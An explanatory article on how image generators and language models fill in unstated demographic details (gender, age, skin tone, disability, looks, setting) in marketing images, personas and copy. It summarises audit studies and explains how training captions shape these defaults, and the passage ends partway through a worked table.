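# Default people in AI-generated marketing images, personas and copy: where they come from and how to test for them

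## What a default is and how a marketing brief becomes a picture or a text

Marketing teams use image generators and language models, which can invent people, to make advertising pictures, product copy and personas. A persona is a description of an invented customer. Teams plan campaigns around it or have a model answer survey questions as that customer. The request, or prompt, describes only part of the invented person, and the model fills in the rest. A *default* is what a model tends to produce for an attribute that the prompt leaves open.

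The brief "a customer enjoying breakfast" gives a role, an activity and a mood. It does not give the customer's age, gender, skin tone or body size, or say whether the customer has a disability. The home could be a high-rise flat or a farmhouse, in Leeds or in Lagos, on a large or small income. A prompt that leaves out such details is *underspecified*, as most working prompts are. *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language* (2026), a study of how image models settle unstated details, lists details for its test prompts to omit deliberately. The list includes gender, age and ethnicity, as well as hair colour, clothing colour, the number of people, the background, the viewpoint and the time of day.

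A picture has to specify nearly all of these, because a photograph-like image can't show a customer of no particular age, for example. Text can leave many of them out, so a line of copy for muesli doesn't have to mention skin. But when a persona template has fields for name, age and salary, the model has to fill in every one.

Models also fill in unstated details of objects. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) compared pictures from plain prompts, such as "generate a car", with pictures from prompts that named a demographic group. The plain pictures most resembled those for some mix of middle-aged, white and male. A kitchen in a marketing image may well reflect a default demographic in the same way, even when the customer's face is cropped out.

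A prompt can still imply an attribute it doesn't state. The prompt "pope", an example from *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), names no demographic attribute but implies several. It is hard to separate what a prompt implies from what it leaves open, even for people who try. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) built the 1,831 test scenes in *IMPLICIT-Bench* around neutral prompts that were meant to leave one attribute unstated. When they showed each prompt on its own to four language models, the models labelled only 74% to 89% of the prompts as neutral.

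### How an image generator makes a picture

Developers train an image generator on a very large collection of images with captions, which are often web pages' descriptions of the images. During training, software adds random noise to an image, and the network estimates that noise from the noisy image and its caption. The software then adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network has learned which visual features tend to go with which words, including what sort of person usually appeared in images with "customer" in the caption.

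Generation runs the exercise in reverse:

1. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers that stand for its content.
2. A random number, the seed, fixes a starting grid of pure noise.
3. The network estimates which part of the grid is noise, given the prompt, and the software subtracts some of it.
4. Step 3 repeats, from a handful of times to several dozen, until a picture remains.

Systems of this kind are called diffusion models. Some commercial products instead build the picture piece by piece, more like the way a language model builds a sentence, and several companies do not publish their design. Either kind of system must fill in details that the prompt leaves out, so if the prompt gives no age, the random start and the learned associations together determine how old the person looks.

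Before these steps, many products have a language model expand the user's few words into a long description. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) gives an example in which the prompt "a cab driver" became a scene with a vintage taxi, a worn leather jacket and sunlight on "his weathered face". The language model had chosen the driver's gender and approximate age before the image model drew anything. Someone who tests only the finished picture would see the skew but could easily blame the image model for it.

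### How a language model writes a customer

Developers train a language model on text alone, to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of writing. They then tune it on example answers and human ratings. When the model writes, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

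Suppose a marketer asks for a persona of the breakfast customer and the model is about to choose a first name. The probabilities might be 40% for "Sarah", 25% for "Emma" and 10% for "David", with the rest spread over many other names (the numbers are invented). A few early draws like this one settle much of the persona, because every later token depends on them. If the model draws "Sarah", the pronoun will almost certainly be "she", and the age, job and hobbies will be ones that tend to follow that name in this type of text.

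Copy works the same way, but its defaults are harder to see. A line such as "for those mornings when the commute won't wait" mentions no one, but it implies a reader with a job away from home and regular hours, which leaves out pensioners and night-shift workers.

### Why a single output cannot show a default

Two runs of the breakfast prompt will usually give different results because the seed or the sampled tokens differ, so a reviewer can't identify a default from one picture. Even three may mislead. If a generator draws a woman 30% of the time and a man otherwise, three pictures in a row will all show men about one time in three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34), and a reviewer who stopped there might conclude that it never draws women.

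*DefaultShift* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a semantic default as the distribution of an unspecified attribute over repeated outputs from one prompt. A category's share is the number of outputs with that label divided by the number of outputs that could be labeled. If 50 breakfast pictures contain 36 customers with light skin, 9 with dark skin and 5 whose skin is out of view, the light-skinned share is 36 out of 45, or 80%. The skew exists only in the set, and none of the 36 pictures is wrong on its own.

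Most of the paper's measurements concern the colour of objects, not people, but two results carry over. The paper compares 14 fast image generators with the slower models they are meant to replace, and finds that the favoured colours shifted while individual pictures stayed plausible. Defaults are therefore specific to a model version, and a test of last year's version is weak evidence about this year's. When the prompt named the colour, the difference between fast and slow models shrank by 74% to 90% across five of the fast generators, which is good evidence that defaults fill in what a prompt leaves unspecified.

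A small batch of outputs can suggest a lean where there is none, or miss a real one. In simulations by Yin and colleagues, on average about a fifth of one batch of 64 outputs would have had to change category to match another batch from the same distribution. The difference is smaller for an attribute with two categories than for the eleven colours they used. Dai and colleagues used three seeds per prompt to distinguish a lean from a one-off result. They then generated new images for 300 of the scenes that had seemed to lean toward a stereotype on Qwen-Image, an open image generator, and 61% leaned that way again. Of 300 scenes that had shown no lean, 9% leaned toward a stereotype in the new images. Three images per prompt are therefore informative about a large collection of prompts but a poor basis for judging any one of them.

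A model's profiles can also differ in their details while a default, such as gender, hardly varies. Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, asked four language models for profiles of workers in 41 US occupations, up to 10,000 times per occupation, each time in a fresh session. For two of the models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, all the profiles in a typical occupation had the same gender. A marketer who asks such a model for five personas gets five different life stories and may not notice that all five people have the same gender.

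### Who appears, and how they appear

Outputs can be skewed in two ways, which need different measurements. *Under-representation* means a group appears less often than it should under the chosen comparison. *Stereotyped portrayal* means a group appears mainly in a narrow set of roles, looks or settings, however often it appears.

The worker profiles contain a clear case of each. Against US labour statistics, Black workers' share was about 9 percentage points too low on average across the four models. That is a large part of a small group, and van der Linden and colleagues describe Black workers as nearly erased from many occupations. Hispanic workers had the opposite problem. Their share was 17 points too high on average, so a simple count would suggest that the models served them well. But the models put them heavily into service work: the Hispanic share of housekeepers was some 48 points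 above the real one, and in Gemini 2.5's output it reached 99.9%. Gemini was also the model whose racial mix within occupations was about as varied as the real workforce's, so more variety overall did not remove the stereotype. (None of the four models is a current flagship.)

Language models now include more women in invented biographies, but still describe women and men in stereotyped ways. For *More of the Same* (March 2025), Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues asked three models for personas and biographies in 63 occupations without specifying a gender. Earlier models had associated men with male-dominated jobs, but these three produced more women than men on average, and more women than US labour statistics would predict. The share of women barely changed in plumbing, carpentry and other manual trades. Words about care, empathy and physical appearance were still associated with women,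 and the two genders were given different sports. One stereotype had reversed, with family words now used more for men. Gendered wording also grew stronger between GPT-3.5 and the newer GPT-4o-mini. When the prompt didn't specify a gender, the newer model's descriptions of women were closer, on average, to those it wrote when asked for a woman, and the same was true for men.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found a related pattern in story openings. Ten language models each wrote 75 openings for each of 106 occupations, and women were typically the main character in 65% to more than 80% of them. Yet when the researchers ranked the occupations by the share of women in the stories, the order was closer to people's stereotypes about those jobs than to the actual workforce for all ten models.

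A campaign can also portray a group well but show too few of its members. For example, a cereal campaign of forty pictures might include only one customer over 65, and show her with a job, friends and a bicycle. The Unstereotype Alliance, an advertising industry group convened by UN Women, makes roughly the same distinction in its guidance for marketers, separating "presence" (who features in an advertisement) from "personality" (how much depth the character has).

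### Where marketing teams use these tools

The Unstereotype Alliance's guidance, *The 3Cs Playbook* (2026), places generative AI at almost every stage of a campaign, from audience research and the brief through character development to finished assets and testing. The order of the stages matters because a default introduced early can be harder to recognize later. If a language model invents "Sarah, 34, a marketing manager" during research and someone pastes her into the brief, the prompt that reaches the image generator specifies a 34-year-old woman in a bright modern kitchen. The prompt no longer looks underspecified, and her age looks like a decision even though nobody on the team chose it.

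Almost all marketers use the tools for some purpose. Forrester's *Nine In 10 US Marketing Agencies Use AI To Cut Costs* (2026), which presents research with the agency association 4As, also reports that 70% of agencies use generative AI for research and competitive intelligence. A survey of British advertisers by their trade body ISBA (2026) found that 99% were "engaging with" generative AI, which could mean many things. The survey also found that 65% use it regularly, which is a more useful figure. Neither organisation publishes a sample size alongside these figures.

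The playbook states that 88% of UK agencies already use generative AI, citing the yearly census by the agencies' trade body. In the census summary from IPA (2026), however, 88.3% is the share of agencies reporting that AI has "a considerable impact" on how they work. The share that uses AI at all could well be higher.

Public data on the use of AI to create personas is limited. *State of Data 2025* (2025), from the US digital advertising trade body IAB, lists generating audience personas from synthetic data as one use of AI in media campaigns, but the headline adoption numbers above do not separate personas from other research.

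There are better figures for finished advertisements, though they measure different things. Digiday's *Marketers embrace AI for social and retail media* surveyed just over 100 marketing professionals in early 2026, and 49% reported using AI in social media campaigns. Marketing Dive reported an IAB survey's estimate that advertisers made or enhanced 30% of digital video ads with generative AI in 2025. The survey covered 368 advertisers in February and March of that year, according to Mediastreet. The 39% for 2026 often quoted alongside the 30% is those advertisers' forecast. The "enhanced" ads include some with no invented person in them.

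A scan of published ads gives a lower figure. In September 2026, Resemble AI, a company that sells software for detecting synthetic media, ran its detector over 37,768 image and video files from Facebook and Instagram ads. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector flagged 8.9% of the files, and that 46% of the flagged files the company then labeled showed a person. So roughly one ad file in 25 showed a person in AI-made or AI-altered material. The company has a commercial interest in a high number, but it calls its rates a floor because it checked the sound in only a small part of the collection.

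## Which defaults current image generators show

Most people in AI-made portraits look younger than 40, which is the most consistent finding in recent audits. Light skin is also common, though less universal than the best-known figure suggests. Two leading products have opposite gender defaults. Defaults change between versions, so the many published figures for older releases of Stable Diffusion and DALL·E are now mostly useful as history.

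### Gender

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two commercial generators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (better known as Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on 28 January 2026. Each made 400 images for each of four prompts, 3,200 in all. The prompts were "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic". Software then estimated gender, race and age from the faces.

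Nano Banana drew women in 94% of its images, while GPT Image 1.5 drew men in 71%. Anyone who pooled the two sets would report 62% women, a mild skew that neither product has. For GPT Image 1.5, the result also depended heavily on the wording. These are the shares of women:

| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Nano Banana |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
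| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |

Changing "a human being" to "someone" in the prompt cut the share of men in GPT Image 1.5's images from 99% to under 28%. Balestri suggests that the model associates "someone" with women, but this mostly restates the result. An audit that used only one of these prompts could have reported either default, depending on which one.

Adding an adjective can have a similar effect. For *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) at the University of Würzburg generated 1,344 portraits with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) in March and April 2025. Women appeared in 73% of the portraits for "person" but only 23% of those for "competent person". SDXL went from 56 women in 64 images to none. Midjourney still showed women in 42% of its images, which is too close to half to indicate a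 lean in a batch of 64. The researchers had expected "warm person" to produce more women than "person", but the shares were almost the same. Two of the three generators had little room for an increase because their shares for "person" were already high.

More than half of the images in that study came from prompts that named a gender, and the researchers examined how the people in them appeared. Women smiled more intensely than men in DALL·E 3 and SDXL. Across the three generators, women's heads tilted further to the side (7.7 degrees against 5.6) and their faces filled less of the picture (10% against 13%). Earlier research links all three patterns to portraying women as subordinate. However, SDXL gave men and women equally large faces, and Midjourney showed no reliable difference in tilt. The generators also differed in ways unrelated to gender. Everyone in DALL·E 3's portraits of men and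 women smiled, while almost nobody in Midjourney's did.

Occupations have their own defaults. In *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) found that portraits of people in science and technology professions almost exclusively showed older white men. According to the later Würzburg study, those images came from Midjourney in 2023, so they are weak evidence about today's version.

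*BAFIS* (2026) is a collection of occupation images generated from English and German prompts. Overall, the generators' gender splits were no more skewed than German employment statistics for 2024, whereas in earlier comparisons with US statistics, generators exaggerated the real imbalance. In technical and engineering jobs, all but one of the generators drew a smaller share of men than in the German statistics. German prompts produced less gender skew than English ones in most job categories.

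Models that anyone can download vary as widely as the commercial ones. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, generated 56,000 faces with eight such models, released between 2023 and 2025. Four came from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. Each model made 1,000 faces from a plain prompt for a front-facing photorealistic portrait of a person, and another 6,000 from prompts that added an emotion. The plain prompt gave these results:

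| Generator | Women | Black people | Under 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX Schnell | 36% | 9% | 79% |
| Proteus V0.3 | 3% | 0.9% | 92% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 17% | 14% | 97% |
| SANA 1.5 | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| Hunyuan-DiT (Chinese) | 82% | 0.1% | 95% |
| Qwen-Image (Chinese) | 13% | 20% | 82% |
| Kolors (Chinese) | 46% | 0.3% | 93% |
| Wan2.1 (Chinese) | 47% | 20% | 98% |
| World population | 50% | 17% | 63% |

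The world figure for Black people is a rough estimate, because Wei and colleagues assigned most countries to a single racial group. The table contradicts any general claim that image generators default to men, or that they default to women. Chinese and Western models differed far less as groups than individual models did within each group.

Kolors looks balanced in the table, but only for English prompts. With an equivalent Chinese prompt that had no gender marker, the share of women fell from 46% to 0.3%. The other three Chinese models showed no such drop. For a campaign that runs in several languages, testing only in English may miss defaults that appear in the others.

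### Age

The table understates the age skew because "under 40" includes children, whom most of the models rarely generated. In six of the eight models, people aged 20 to 39 made up more than 80% of the faces. SANA was an outlier, as over 60% of its faces were white girls and young women whose age the software estimated at 10 to 19.

The commercial models Balestri tested fit the same pattern. The average estimated age was 26.5 in Nano Banana's images and 31.7 in GPT Image 1.5's, and both models rarely drew children or old people. Wei and colleagues also compared the Western models with the US and European populations, which are older than the world's, and the Chinese models with China's. All eight still drew far too many young adults and too few old people. Age is therefore the default least likely to disappear when the comparison population changes.

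Prompts that describe an event can produce middle-aged people, but few older ones. *EmergencyBias* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven generators, including GPT Image 1.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, on scenes such as a car accident or a fall on a subway platform. When the prompt didn't describe the people, 57% of those in danger were middle-aged and 8% were older. Among the nearest bystanders, 59% were middle-aged and 3% were older. Apart from the 2023 portraits of scientists, none of these audits found a generator that readily draws people over 60.

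### Skin tone and race

Balestri reports that the software classed more than 96% of the people overall as white. The share was 95.9% for Nano Banana and 96.9% for GPT Image 1.5. The software labeled none of Nano Banana's 1,600 people as Black or Asian. Among GPT Image 1.5's people, it labeled 38 as Black and 6 as Asian.

GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana drew about the same share of "white" people, but the skin tones in their images differed noticeably. On the ten-step Monk scale, where 1 is the lightest, GPT Image 1.5 averaged between 3.4 and 3.9 depending on the prompt, and Nano Banana between 4.2 and 5.1. Balestri attributes part of the gap to blush and warm-toned make-up on the women who dominate Nano Banana's output.

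That helps explain an apparent conflict between the studies. In Tang and colleagues' emergency scenes, medium skin tones were more common than light ones, making up 68% of the people in danger and 50% of the bystanders. But "medium" there means steps 4 to 6 of a ten-point scale, a range that would include Nano Banana's average "white" person. The studies may differ more in how they label skin tones than in what the generators draw. Dark skin is scarce across the studies, and Tang and colleagues found it in fewer than 7% of people in either role.

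The open models differ more. Over 80% of the faces generated by Proteus, SANA and Kolors were white, while about 90% of Hunyuan's were Asian. The share of Black people in images from Qwen-Image and Wan2.1 was slightly above the world estimate. Models developed in China did not necessarily generate Chinese-looking people, even when prompted in Chinese. With Chinese prompts, the white share rose in three of the four Chinese models, including Hunyuan.

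*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested three generators with prompts that hint at race without naming it, using 50 places, 50 occupations and 50 surnames. It compared the generated faces with census data for those places, occupations and surnames. Google's Imagen 4 Fast over-represented white people most, and gave people lighter and more uniform skin. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo had the widest range of skin tones, but its output was furthest from the census overall.

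Checking one attribute at a time can also miss gaps in how attributes combine. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's faces in the table were 97% under 40, 17% women and 14% Black. If those attributes were unrelated, about 23 of its 1,000 faces would be young Black women (0.974 × 0.172 × 0.139 = 0.023), but only 6 were. Averaged over the eight models, young Black women made up 1.3% of the faces, against roughly 5.3% of the world's people. Four models generated none, which is less surprising because they generated almost no Black people at all. Only Wan2.1, at 6.4%, exceeded the world figure.

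### Emotion words

Marketing prompts usually mention a mood, and a mood word changes the mix of genders, races and ages in the images as well as the expressions. Wei and colleagues added "happy", "sad", "angry", "surprised", "fearful" or "disgusted" to the plain prompt. They then measured what share of the images would have to change category to match the plain prompt's mix, averaged over gender, race and age. This share ranged from 17% for "happy" to 48% for "angry".

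The negative emotion words mostly produced more men, more white people and older faces. With "angry", the share of faces aged 20 to 39 fell from 80% to 40%, while the share aged 40 to 59 rose from under 8% to 54%. With "disgusted", the white share rose from 49% to 81% and the Asian share fell from 26% to 2%. Men made up about 58% of the faces for the plain prompt and 74% for "sad", which doesn't match the usual human stereotype associating sadness and fear with women. The models seem to have one rough category for unpleasant feelings instead of a separate stereotype for each.

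The shift in age is probably real, although the labeling software might mistake a scowling young face for an older one. Wei and colleagues tested the software on faces generated from prompts that stated both an age and an emotion. Whatever the emotion, it seldom put young, middle-aged or old people in the wrong age group.

Most advertisements show happy people, and "happy" produced the smallest shift. The larger shifts would affect advertisements that open with a problem, such as a customer in pain before taking a painkiller or unhappy with a phone contract before switching to a better one. The study didn't test "frustrated" or "tired", which prompts for these advertisements would probably use, but "unhappy" produced much the same people as "sad".

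### Disability

*Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) introduces INCLUDE-BENCH, the largest test of how generators depict disabled people. Its 119,680 images come from 17 generators, including Nano Banana and GPT-Image-1-mini, which each produced 20 images for each of 352 prompts. Some prompts asked only for a "photo of a disabled person", while others asked for disabled people in parks, museums and cafés, or reading, cooking and playing sport. Each prompt had a counterpart that didn't mention disability.

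For "disabled" and "mobility impaired", all 17 generators mostly drew someone in a wheelchair. When software grouped the images into ten clusters by similarity, wheelchairs defined two of them. One mainly showed elderly men in public places, and the other elderly women at home or in social settings. Images for "blind" leaned toward elderly men and often included a blindfold, which sighted people wear. Images for "deaf" emphasised hands and gestures, and more often showed young men.

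Mentioning a disability also reversed the usual age default. Elderly white women appeared about 11 times as often when "disabled" was added to otherwise identical prompts, and almost 20 times as often when "mobility impaired" was added. Young white women appeared less than a third as often with "disabled". The ratios for elderly women are large partly because the generators rarely draw them otherwise.

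The benchmark measures what happens when a prompt mentions disability, and it gives less evidence of how often disabled people appear when the prompt doesn't. Prompts with "disabled", "impaired" or "mobility impaired" account for 98% of the images in one wheelchair cluster and 90% in the other, which suggests that generators don't often put wheelchair users in ordinary scenes unless asked. Lichtenberg and colleagues cite an estimate that 16% of the world's people have a disability. Many of them show no visible sign of it, and counting faces or wheelchairs would miss them, so it would be difficult to measure directly how often disabled people appear.

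Images of wheelchair users scored lowest for warmth and competence, based on how closely image-matching software matched each picture to words for those traits. Adding an activity or setting raised both scores. No disabled people rated the images, so the scores are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of how a viewer would feel.

A smaller study led from the University of Zurich supports the result about wheelchairs. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models*, generated 100 images per prompt with SDXL and DALL·E 3 in July 2025. They measured how closely pictures of "a person with a disability" resembled pictures of people with specific disabilities, on a scale where 1 means identical. SDXL's generic pictures scored 0.90 for similarity to pictures of people with a mobility impairment, 0.81 for blind people and 0.82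 for deaf people. DALL·E 3's were also most similar to pictures of people with a mobility impairment, but by a smaller margin (0.84, compared with 0.80 for blind people and 0.79 for deaf people).

The same researchers compared SDXL's and DALL·E 3's pictures of people with depression, anxiety disorders and bipolar disorder. Software scored SDXL's pictures as more negative, but three human raters chose DALL·E 3's picture as the more negative in 66 of 93 comparisons. DALL·E 3's scenes were more detailed, and the detail may have conveyed sadness that the software did not detect. The human result is tentative because there were only three raters, but it suggests caution about automatic scores for an image's tone.

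### Attractiveness and body size

Generators also have a default for looks. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) examined 51,300 faces from 27 generators released between 2022 and 2026, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana 2 and Midjourney v8. The prompts named a racial, ethnic or national group, a sex and sometimes an occupation, but never mentioned appearance.

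For part of the study, 550 US adults rated 1,374 generated and photographed faces from 1 to 7. Photographs of real people averaged 3.1. All 23 generators with enough rated images scored higher, by 0.3 to 2.1 points. Automatic scores suggested that newer releases had moved closer to ordinary faces, but the human ratings did not support this. OpenAI's gap above the photographs shrank only from 2.06 to 1.81 points, and Midjourney's grew from 0.97 in version 6 to 1.62 in version 8.

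Faces generated from prompts for white people also scored higher on attractiveness than those for Black people, in every generator and on both of the study's main automatic measures. The measuring software could be biased, so the researchers ran it on photographs too. On one measure, the gap was 0.23 standard deviations in photographs and 0.61 in generated faces. Bias in the software would affect both sets, so it can't account for the difference between the two gaps. A campaign could therefore include the right number of Black customers and still portray its white customers more flatteringly.

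AI-generated faces may also affect how viewers judge real people. In an experiment with 570 people, those who had seen highly attractive AI-made faces rated real job candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy. Retouched photographs had no such effect.

Evidence from users is older and smaller. For *Imagining the Far East* (2025), participants made 675 images of East Asian women with DALL·E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. They were satisfied with 44% of the images, and nobody got a satisfactory one on the first attempt. The bias they described most often was Western-style make-up, part of a broader pattern of westernised looks. Counting East Asian faces would not have revealed this bias.

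There is much less evidence on body size. *EquiSteer* (2026), which presents a method for correcting skewed output, sorted people in images from SDXL and the open model SANA 1.5 into slim, average and heavy builds, using 1,000 images for each combination of occupation and model. CLIP, a widely used program for matching images to text, proved unreliable for labelling body type. When the researchers replaced its labels with those of GPT-4o, which agreed well with human judges, the measured effect of the correction became much larger. The reliability of a claim that a generator "only draws slim people" therefore depends on how body type was labelled.

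### Places, homes and income

*Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) reports that two older models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux-1, usually defaulted to Western scenes. Both placed a "beautiful" town or city in a Western setting 99% of the time. Their images of weddings, holidays and funerals were also mostly Western, up to 100% in some cases.

The same study has some of the clearest evidence on affluence. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts with words such as "rich", "advanced" and "peaceful" produced Western places in 99% of images. With "poor", "ugly" and "underdeveloped", about a third were Western and more than a third were African. Neither model is recent, and the result may not hold for current ones. It still suggests checking images for travel, property and banking campaigns, whose prompts are likely to ask for an attractive or prosperous place without naming a country.

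*Back to the Communities* (2025) records how people outside the West experience image generators' defaults. In one exercise, participants generated images of "children engaging with technology", then changed the prompt to African children, and then to children in a Congolese village. Many found the Western default harmful. Some accepted that a generator needs a default when a prompt is vague, but not that it should always be the same one. One suggestion was that the tool offer images from several cultures at once.

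One set of results also shows a default for poverty. *GLEaN* (2026) blended 1,000 or more images per prompt into a single portrait. For "a homeless person", the images were 96% male, with a dark average skin tone of 8.2 on the Monk scale. But images of "an activist" averaged 7.5 in the same table, so much of the darkness may come from the generator or the labeling rather than from the mention of homelessness.

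Income is hard to measure in a picture. Dai and colleagues included 73 scenes built on stereotypes about social and economic status in IMPLICIT-Bench, the collection of neutral prompts. When two AI judges looked at the pictures Qwen-Image drew for those prompts, one couldn't assign 72% of them to either side of the stereotype, and the other couldn't assign 83%. Dai and colleagues warn that a low rate of stereotypes in this category doesn't show that a model avoids them. The people might still have looked well off in ways the judges weren't asked about, such as the size of the kitchen.

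Household type is even harder to assess from these audits, because most of them crop or select a single face. A portrait can't show whether the generator depicts "a family" with two parents, a grandmother or no children. A company selling insurance or groceries would have to count household types in its own images.

### Products

*When Cars Have Stereotypes* audits images of objects, which are closer to what many marketing teams make. It covers 8,000 images of cars, laptops, backpacks, cups, teddy bears, sofas, toasters and clocks from GPT Image-1, Imagen 4, FLUX.2 Pro, Qwen-Image and SDXL. Each model generated 20 images for each plain prompt and 20 for each version "for" one of nine groups, such as "for women" or "for elderly".

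The plain products lean only modestly toward middle-aged and white customers. On a scale from 0 (the same mix of colours and styles) to 1 (nothing in common), products for middle-aged people differed from the plain ones by 0.22 and those for white people by 0.23, compared with 0.30 for elderly people and for women. The pattern also varies by model. In Qwen-Image and SDXL, the plain products were closest to those for men. The paper calls the pattern robust, but the correlation it reports across models and objects is only 0.37, so a team should check its own product before assuming the same default customer.

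Naming a group had a stronger effect. In 852 cases, about a quarter of those checked, all 20 images matched on an attribute such as colour. Every laptop that FLUX.2 Pro drew for women was rose gold, and every sofa it drew for men was charcoal grey. GPT Image-1 sometimes printed the audience on the product, as in "Toaster for Elderly". Imagen 4 and FLUX.2 Pro responded to "cup for women" with menstrual cups.

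SDXL and Imagen 4 appeared more varied, partly because some of their images did not follow the instruction to show one product and no people. This happened in 56% of SDXL's images and 22% of Imagen 4's. Extra objects and magazine-style layouts raise a diversity score without making the product any less stereotyped.

### The newest generators

The two models Balestri tested already have successors, GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. Researchers have tested both successors, but most did not examine who appears when the prompt says only "a person".

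In the broadest comparison, Dai and colleagues ran the neutral prompts of IMPLICIT-Bench on four generators, and an AI judge scored each image from 0 to 5 for how strongly it showed the stereotype. GPT Image 2 had the highest average, 3.49, compared with 3.22 for Stable Diffusion 3, a much older model. GPT Image 2 also followed prompts best, matching 99.6% of them, so following prompts more closely evidently doesn't bring weaker defaults. In one example, a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony, all four generators drew a white couple.

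These averages are more useful for ranking the generators than for predicting their scores in everyday use. Dai and colleagues kept only the scenes in which Qwen-Image already leaned toward a stereotype, so a random selection of marketing prompts would probably produce lower scores.

The evidence on Nano Banana 2 is mixed. Tang and colleagues tested the model behind it, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, and found the smallest overall skew of their seven generators. Its gender split in emergency scenes was on average 9 percentage points from even, compared with 28 for GPT Image 1.5. The original Nano Banana was far more skewed, at 94% women, but the prompts differed too much to show whether Google had changed the default. In a short repeat of the object audit, Nano Banana 2 still produced rose gold laptops for women. It averaged 3.16 on IMPLICIT-Bench, the lowest of the four generators. However, it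 returned no image for 21% of the requests, mostly in scenes about race, religion and profession, so its score leaves out many of the scenes where a stereotype was most likely.

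## How the make-up of training data becomes a default

An image generator can acquire a default without anyone choosing it. It learns from captioned images, and when a prompt doesn't specify an attribute, it fills that attribute in based on images whose captions didn't specify it either. The people in those images can differ much from the people in the whole collection, so counting all the training images can give the wrong explanation for a skewed result.

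### From captions to a default

For the prompt "a mechanic", the process runs as follows:

1. The training collection contains many photographs of mechanics. One might have the caption "mechanic checking an engine", and another "female mechanic checking an engine".
2. The network estimates the noise in each photograph more accurately if it can predict from the caption what is underneath, such as overalls, tools and a certain kind of face.
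3. When the caption includes "female", the network learns to link that word to a woman's features. When the caption doesn't mention gender, the best the network can do is learn how often men and women appear with captions like that one.
4. The prompt "a mechanic" resembles the captions that don't mention gender, so over many pictures the shares of men and women come out close to those in the images with such captions.

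A caption is *marked* for an attribute if it states that attribute and *unmarked* if it doesn't. The same caption can be marked for gender and unmarked for age.

Step 4 describes an ideal network. A real one has no list of captions to search, and it treats similar wordings alike, so what it learns from "engineer" and even "female mechanic" also affects its output for "mechanic". Still, the basic process seems to copy proportions well. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained generators on celebrity portraits and fashion photographs without captions. For clear-cut attributes, such as glasses in the portraits, the shares in generated and real images differed by an average of 0.7 percentage points for the portraits and 1.0 for the fashion photographs.

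The differences were larger, at 3.3 and 4.7 points, for attributes that come in degrees, such as looking young or smiling. Part of this may be a measurement problem, because many faces fall close to the labeling software's cutoff between "young" and "not young", and a slight change in the images can move them across it.

### Who appears in the training images

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, counted the people in a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. Software drew a box around each person it detected, and the researchers discarded boxes too small to judge. That left almost 200 million boxes in 108 million images. Three models that can answer questions about pictures then labeled samples of the boxes for perceived gender and for race or ethnicity. The researchers trained a faster classifier, mostly on boxes where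 all three models agreed, and ran it on the full set.

Two people checked 648 of the images. They agreed with each other only slightly more than with the classifier (0.65 versus 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), largely because race is hard to judge from a picture.

About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women, with the rest mixed or unclear. About 28% showed white people, roughly four times the share showing Black people, the next largest group. The classifier labeled race as unclear in more than half of the boxes, so white people appeared in a majority of the boxes it did assign to a racial group.

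The racial skew is large enough to suggest why light-skinned people dominate many generators' output. The gender skew is much smaller, with women making up about 45% of the people labeled as men or women. A split that close to even can't by itself explain why some generators draw almost no women and others almost no men. Girrbach and colleagues didn't label age, so their count can't show whether the default toward young adults starts in the data.

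The collection also links groups to particular subjects. In images whose captions contained words about crime, the share of Middle Eastern people was about three times its usual level and the share of Black people was about 1.5 times, while the share of white people was 22% lower. Pregnancy, ageing and flowers were among the topics most strongly linked to white people, and markets and food were among those linked to Southeast Asian people. Mentioning flowers in a prompt for a flower-delivery advertisement may therefore make a white customer more likely to appear.

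*BiasIG* (2026), a comparison of eight generators, argues that scarcity alone can't account for patterns like these. All eight models leaned toward stereotypes in particular contexts, whereas scarcity alone should make a model leave a group out to much the same extent in every scene. The likely reason for the stereotypes is that training data reflects what people choose to photograph and describe, as well as how many pictures they take of each group.

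### Marked and unmarked captions

People often state an attribute when it seems unusual. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) examined captions for 62 occupations in a later LAION collection, which was used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. On average, 59.5% of the captions stated a gender, but the rate depended on who was in the picture. For mechanics, 68% of the captions for women stated a gender, compared with 30% of those for men.

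Suppose a collection contains 500 pictures of mechanics, 400 of men and 100 of women. The totals are invented, but the real marking rates would divide them like this:

| Captions | Men | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 100 | 20% |
| Marked for gender | 120 | 68 | 36% |
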